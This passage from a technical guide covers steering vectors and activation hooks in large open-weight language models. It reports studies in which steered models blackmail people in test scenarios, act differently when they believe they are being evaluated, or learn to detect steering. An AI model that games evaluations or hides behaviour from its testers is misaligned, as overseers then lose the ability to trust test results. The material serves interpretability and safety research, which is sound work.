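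A researcher should therefore check both that a tool loads the model and that its patches pass the full-replacement test at a middle layer. A tool may load the model long before its patches pass. These results can also become outdated when a new version is released. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro 100 days after K3, and there is no reason to expect patching code written for K3's latent layers to handle the new indexer correctly.

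Until a tool passes that test, the dependable way to intervene is to put PyTorch hooks on the developer's reference code. DeepSeek publishes its inference code with the weights and refers readers to that code for details missing from its report. The researcher finds where the code updates the streams or appends a block, and places the hook there. This takes longer than calling a library, but the researcher can see exactly what the patch replaces.

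Debugging such code takes much less compute on a small model with the same design. For hyper-connections, the model from Peng and colleagues is suitable and fits on almost any GPU. For Attention Residuals, *4995 paper*, an unofficial replication on Hugging Face, offers two models of one billion parameters, one with block Attention Residuals and one with an ordinary residual stream. Both were trained on only 1.47 billion tokens, so they probably can't place the Colosseum in Rome. They can still be used to test whether a hook replaces the full state, because the test checks whether the two runs' logits match, not whether either answer is right. Among full-size models with hyper-connections, GLM-5.3-Flash is smaller than DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 320 billion parameters against 1.6 trillion, but a study on it also has to handle linear and sparse attention. *Motif 3* (2026) also uses four streams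 but with a modified update, so code for DeepSeek V4 needs to be checked again before it is used there.

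## Steering the model while it generates text

Unlike a patch, which usually acts once on a fixed prompt, a steering vector acts at every token the model generates. A 300-token answer therefore contains 300 interventions, and the earlier ones also affect later tokens through the KV cache.

### Building the vector

Suppose a group wants Muse Glimmer to admit more often that it is unsure. It writes n pairs of prompts that ask the same question, one with an instruction to answer cautiously (+) and one with an instruction to answer confidently (−). It captures the residual vector at one layer for each prompt and averages the differences:

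v = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Researchers often capture activations at the last token of the prompt, after applying the chat template and just before the model's first word. The forum post *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* did this with 270 pairs of prompts contrasting an automated grader with a human one. The prompts also contained tasks, such as a simple coding problem.

The number of pairs needed depends on how well they agree. Let ρ be the average cosine similarity between the differences of two pairs, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. If the disagreement is only random noise, the cosine between v and the vector that unlimited pairs would give is about

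√(nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

With ρ = 0.1, this is 0.32 for a single pair, 0.60 for 5, 0.90 for 40 and 0.98 for 270. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this experimentally by rebuilding its vector from 500 random subsets of each size and comparing the results with the vector from all the pairs. The direction stabilized well before the 40 pairs the study used.

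Adding more prompt pairs doesn't remove a difference that all the pairs share. If every cautious prompt is also longer than its partner, the steering vector will partly represent length.

### Strength, layer and positions

A strength of 2 means little without the length of the vector and the length of the residual stream. If the residual vector has length 200 and v has length 20, adding 2v changes the activation by 20% of its size. At a later layer where the residual vector has length 800, the same addition is only 5%. *Selective Disclosure* therefore expresses strength as a fraction of the residual vector's length, with v̂ for v scaled to length 1:

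h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂

The next layer normalises its input, so adding v also shrinks everything else in the vector. The table shows the effect when v̂ is perpendicular to h, and most pairs of directions in a space this large are nearly perpendicular.

| α | Length of h′ relative to h | Change of direction | Original content after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 6° | 99.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.04 | 17° | 96% |
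| 1 | 1.41 | 45° | 71% |
| 1.5 | 1.80 | 56° | 55% |

In the Transformers library, the hook takes four lines:

```python
def steer(module, inputs, output):
    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    h = h + alpha * h.norm(dim=-1, keepdim=True) * v_hat
    return (h, *output[1:]) if isinstance(output, tuple) else h
```

This steers the prompt as well as the answer, so it changes how the model processes the question. The hook can skip the prefill pass to steer only the answer, but this leaves the first generated token unsteered, because the model computes it from the last position of the prompt. Skipping the first position is also wise, because the residual vector there is huge and the hook would add an equally large multiple of v̂.

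The choice of layer matters as much as the strength. Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground* compares eight sets of layers in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The third column is the multiplier times the number of layers. The last column gives the share of outputs that were unusable because they were repetitive, gibberish or completely off topic.

| Layers steered | Multiplier | Total | Unusable |
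|---|---|---|---|
| 5 global layers, evenly spaced | 0.75 | 3.8 | 0% |
| 12 middle layers | 0.75 | 9.0 | 13% |
| 13 middle to late layers | 0.55 | 7.2 | 57% |
| 12 late layers | 0.55 | 6.6 | 83% |
| 38 layers | 0.35 | 13.3 | 73% |
| 19 middle to late layers | 0.55 | 10.5 | 100% |

The residual stream carries each addition forward, so the additions accumulate when several layers are steered. Their total size can't fully explain the damage, because steering the 12 late layers did far more damage than steering the 12 middle layers, even though the late layers' total was smaller. The best single layer to steer was layer 41, about two thirds of the way up. The same relative depth in Muse Glimmer is layer 34 or 35.

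Each percentage comes from about 30 outputs graded by a language model, and the results table on the same page covers a different Gemma model, so these figures are only a starting point for a sweep. Ramp Labs also found that global attention layers worked better than nearby local ones, and attributes this to their attending to more of the text. I doubt that explanation, because a vector added at a local layer stays in the residual stream and reaches the next global layer at most five layers later.

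The same steering strengths don't work for every concept. Ramp Labs first used one concept's settings for all the others, and some vectors overwhelmed the model while others had little effect, partly because the vectors had different lengths. Scaling every vector to length 1 removes the differences in length.

### Write access on every GPU

Capturing activations can finish during prefill, but steering has to modify them at every decode step. Ordinary hooks don't run during decode when CUDA graphs are in use, so the researcher has to turn the graphs off or use a tool that records the addition of the steering vector as part of the graph. IBM's vLLM Hook v1 does the latter, and Ko and colleagues let each request override the vector, layers and strength.

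A batch may mix steered and unsteered requests, so the steering hook, like a capture hook, has to use the engine's records to find the right rows. Otherwise, it will steer the baseline too. *VERS* ran audits to confirm that it added the vector to the intended tokens. In mixture-of-experts layers, it adds the vector after the layer has combined the experts' outputs.

Under tensor parallelism, capturing the residual vector requires reading it from only one GPU, but steering, like patching, requires changing it on every GPU that shares the layer, as vLLM-Lens does. If only one of four GPUs adds the steering vector, only that GPU's attention heads receive the steered input. If all four add the full vector to their partial results before the engine sums them, the steering is four times too strong.

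With pipeline parallelism, only the machine that holds the steered layer needs the steering vector. In the UK AI Security Institute's four-machine set-up for Kimi K2.5, a vector for layer 40 has to reach only the four GPUs of the third block. Goodfire has steered the related Kimi K2 Thinking, so the size of these models does not in principle prevent steering.

A long answer can also lose its steering partway through. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), which steered with PyTorch hooks in vLLM, reports that when vLLM recomputes cache entries, it doesn't apply the intervention. Later tokens then attend to unsteered keys and values. The study allowed answers of up to 24,576 tokens. Long answers also showed numerical instability, so the study repeated its experiments with several sets of names in the problems.

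### What steering costs in time

Steering adds one vector of 6,656 numbers per token, a negligible amount of arithmetic for a model with Muse Glimmer's 28 billion weights, so any slowdown comes from the surrounding software. In tests by Blum and colleagues, generating each token while steering one layer took more than twice as long with nnsight as with plain vLLM, and more than five times as long with TransformerLens. *Fluid Representations* reports that moving to vLLM hooks cut its experiments from several hours to tens of minutes. Ko and colleagues claim "only a small decoding overhead" for vLLM Hook v1 but give no figure. The 20% slowdown for vLLM-Lens was measured while capturing activations, and steering might slow generation less because it doesn't have to move activations to main memory.

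These differences matter because finding a good setting requires generating many answers. Testing five layers at six strengths on 50 prompts produces 1,500 answers, or 450,000 tokens at 300 tokens per answer. If a decode step for 50 prompts takes 25 milliseconds, Muse Glimmer generates 2,000 tokens a second and finishes in under four minutes. Repeating the sweep with three control vectors brings the total to 15 minutes. At a tenth of the speed, roughly what Transformers would give, all four sweeps would take two and a half hours.

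### Measuring the effect and the damage

A steering vector for caution should make the model more cautious on prompts where caution is relevant, without changing its other answers. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) tests both requirements on Llama-3.1-8B, using 120 prompts related to each target behaviour and 100 unrelated prompts. A refusal vector fails if it also increases refusals on the unrelated prompts.

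The study uses the rise in perplexity to measure damage to fluency. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens))

The researcher can have the unsteered model score the steered model's text by perplexity, which takes one prefill pass per answer. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so an answer that repeats one phrase can score better than a good paragraph. Counting repeated phrases detects this problem. *Selective Disclosure* found no empty or repetitive outputs among 1,120 from Qwen3-14B, even at α = 1.5, and the median length barely changed. These results rule out collapse but don't show that the answers still made sense.

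It also helps to test whether a prompt can produce the same change as steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that produces a marker when it identifies a situation as a test. A line in the system prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker's rate to nearly zero, while steering vectors reduced it less. A prompt may be enough if a study only needs to change behaviour.

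### How reliable steering is

A steering vector can improve the average result while moving many answers the wrong way. If it moves 60% of answers by +2 and 40% by −1, the mean is still +0.8. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports this pattern for vectors trained on 250 samples each and evaluated on 500. Vectors from every type of prompt raised the mean logit difference in the intended direction, yet 29–43% of samples moved the opposite way. On the six datasets that were hardest to steer, the share was around half.

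In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) studied why steering is unreliable in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering worked more reliably when the activation differences within training pairs pointed in similar directions (ρ in the earlier formula). It also worked better when the two sets of activations were well separated along the vector. Seven ways of wording the training prompts gave vectors with different directions but similar success, so rewording the prompts is unlikely to help when a behaviour is hard to steer. Braun attributes the difficulty to the model not representing such behaviours as a single straight direction.

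Both studies measure choices between fixed answers in an old, small model, and they probably share experiments, so they are weak evidence of how often steering fails in Muse Glimmer's free text. They do provide a check that takes little compute, since the researcher can calculate ρ from the captured pairs before generating anything. The researcher should also report the mean effect together with the share of prompts where steering had the opposite of the intended effect. Results from one model also don't reliably predict results from another. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering models towards or away from awareness of being tested changed their compliance with harmful requests, but the size and even direction of the effect varied between models.

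### Steering GLM-5

The UK AI Security Institute tried steering on GLM-5, repeating a method Anthropic uses to find out whether its models behave well only because they notice they are being tested. These details come from Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a news article labelled as AI-generated, so anyone who builds on them should check them against the institute's own post.

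The team made its main vectors from the difference between texts that describe an evaluation and texts that describe real deployment. It made control vectors from pairs unrelated to testing, such as a sentence about a book on the bottom shelf and one about a book on the top shelf. It added each vector at all layers at once while GLM-5 worked through a scenario in which the model could resort to blackmail. The team used mathematics and function-calling tests to check that the model still worked. With the 20 GPUs used in the institute's timing runs, steering every layer would mean changing activations on all of them.

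The shelf vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector meant to suppress awareness of the test. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail. When steered towards the top shelf, the model often said it was in an evaluation, and it didn't blackmail anyone. Stronger steering didn't always have a larger effect. In preliminary results, vectors that changed the model's view of the test's purpose seemed at least as effective as those that suppressed the idea of a test.

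A bookshelf may have mattered because the vectors contained little of their supposed concepts. If each vector came from a single pair and ρ was 0.1, its cosine with the intended direction would be only 0.32, and adding it at every layer would also magnify its other components.

Anthropic got a different result with its own controls. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a system card (Anthropic's published report on a model) in which random controls had substantially smaller effects than the most effective vector. The two findings are compatible if Anthropic's controls were random directions, since the model mostly doesn't use those, whereas it does use the directions that separate real sentences. In a comment on *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, a reader who repeated the experiment found that the original vector raised a power-seeking score from 19 to 33, compared with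 24 for a random vector of the same strength. The reader calls the work rushed. Random directions can also do harm at higher strength. The forum post *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* reports that a "calm" vector removed blackmail and left most outputs coherent, but random directions of equal strength made the text incoherent.

A random vector is therefore too weak a control. A better control is a set of, say, 19 vectors, each built from an unrelated pair with the same procedure, layers and relative strength. If the target vector is no different in kind from these, it has a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest effect of the 20.

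The institute's team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably detect real evaluation gaming. The best support for the method comes from a model whose hidden behaviour was chosen by researchers. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, researchers trained a model to use Python type hints during evaluation but not in deployment. A steering vector made the model act as if it were deployed, even during evaluation.

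Models may also learn to detect steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open-weight models to report when they were being steered. The best model detected 95.5% of steering vectors for concepts absent from its training, with no false alarms on unsteered controls. This result doesn't show that GLM-5 can detect steering without such training.

### Running a vector without hooks

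Some programs accept steering vectors directly. The page for *GLM 5 control vectors* explains how to load them into ik_llama.cpp, a C++ program for running models, as files with an adjustable scale. Some hosts run a customer's adapters but not a customer's code, so the vector has to become part of the weights.

A constant vector fits exactly into a bias. The last matrix of a layer's MLP, W, writes its result to the residual stream. With x for its input, adding a bias b = αv gives

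hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + Wx + αv

which is the same as steering after layer l, apart from rounding. Many current models have no bias there, however, and an engine may reject or ignore one that its code doesn't expect.

The usual adapter, called LoRA, adds a product of two thin matrices instead. In its smallest form, the addition is

u(a·x)

where u is a fixed direction and a·x is a number that depends on the input. With u = αv, this equals the steering vector only when a·x = 1 for every token. The researcher can capture a few tens of thousands of inputs and choose a to minimise Σᵢ(a·xᵢ − 1)². This works well if some coordinate of x hardly varies. If one always lies between 47 and 53, dividing it by 50 gives a number between 0.94 and 1.06, so the strength of steering stays within 6% of the target. In Muse Glimmer, such an adapter has 19,968 + 6,656 = 26,624 numbers and takes 53 kB. The first token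 and the template tokens need a separate check, because their inputs are often unusual.

The match with a hook breaks down in several situations:

- A bias acts on every token the model processes, including the prompt, so it can't steer the answer alone.
- It has a fixed size and can't follow α‖h‖ or a schedule that changes during the answer.
- Gemma 3 normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which rescales the vector. Designs with several residual streams, such as DeepSeek V4, also distribute it in proportions that vary by token.
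- In Kimi K2.5, a bias inside a routed expert would act only on tokens sent to that expert. The shared expert is a better place. Merging a small adapter into 4-bit weights could round most of it away, so it should stay in a separate file.

A trained adapter can imitate steering less directly. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) fine-tuned a student model on the outputs of a steered model, and the steering vector reappeared in the student's hidden states at the steered layers. Conversely, *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness* replaced a one-layer adapter with a trained steering vector that reproduced its behaviour. The vector's direction and the adapter's had a cosine similarity of about 0.5. That is far above chance in a space of thousands of dimensions, but it still leaves an angle of 60°, so matching behaviour doesn't prove that an adapter makes the same internal change as a steering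 hook. The licence's terms on derivatives and guardrails may also apply to anyone who distributes merged weights.

### Signs that something is wrong

A very strong vector should make the text incoherent. If the output at α = 5 is identical to the unsteered answer, the hook isn't changing the activations, and adjusting the vector won't help.

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| No change at any strength | CUDA graphs skip the hook, or the hook changes another request's rows |
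| The effect fades partway through | steering in prefill only, or recomputed cache entries |
| Repetition, or a switch to another language | too strong, too many layers or layers too late |
| Gibberish at low strength | each GPU adds the full vector before the sum, or v isn't scaled to length 1 |
| Fluent text, but the wrong behaviour or none | a vector from another checkpoint, template or layer, or a behaviour with low ρ |

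Models lose coherence in different ways. In Ramp Labs' experiments, strong steering made Qwen 2.5 7B switch to Mandarin in the middle of an answer, while Gemma 3 27B stayed in English and began to repeat itself. A check that only looks for repetition would not detect the switch to Mandarin.

A vector from another checkpoint is harder to spot because it loads without an error if the widths match, and it may even work. According to a set of notes on *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models*, the paper built its vector from 16 prompt pairs on the original model, and the vector still worked after the additional training. To check whether an old vector still applies, the researcher can rebuild it from a few dozen prompt pairs on the new checkpoint and compute the cosine similarity between the two. Unrelated directions in a space of 7,168 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.01 of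 zero. A value near 0.9 means the old vector has carried over, and one near 0.1 means it needs replacing.

The same comparison works for chat templates. A vector built at the last prompt token with reasoning turned on may have little effect when reasoning is off, even if the weights are the same.
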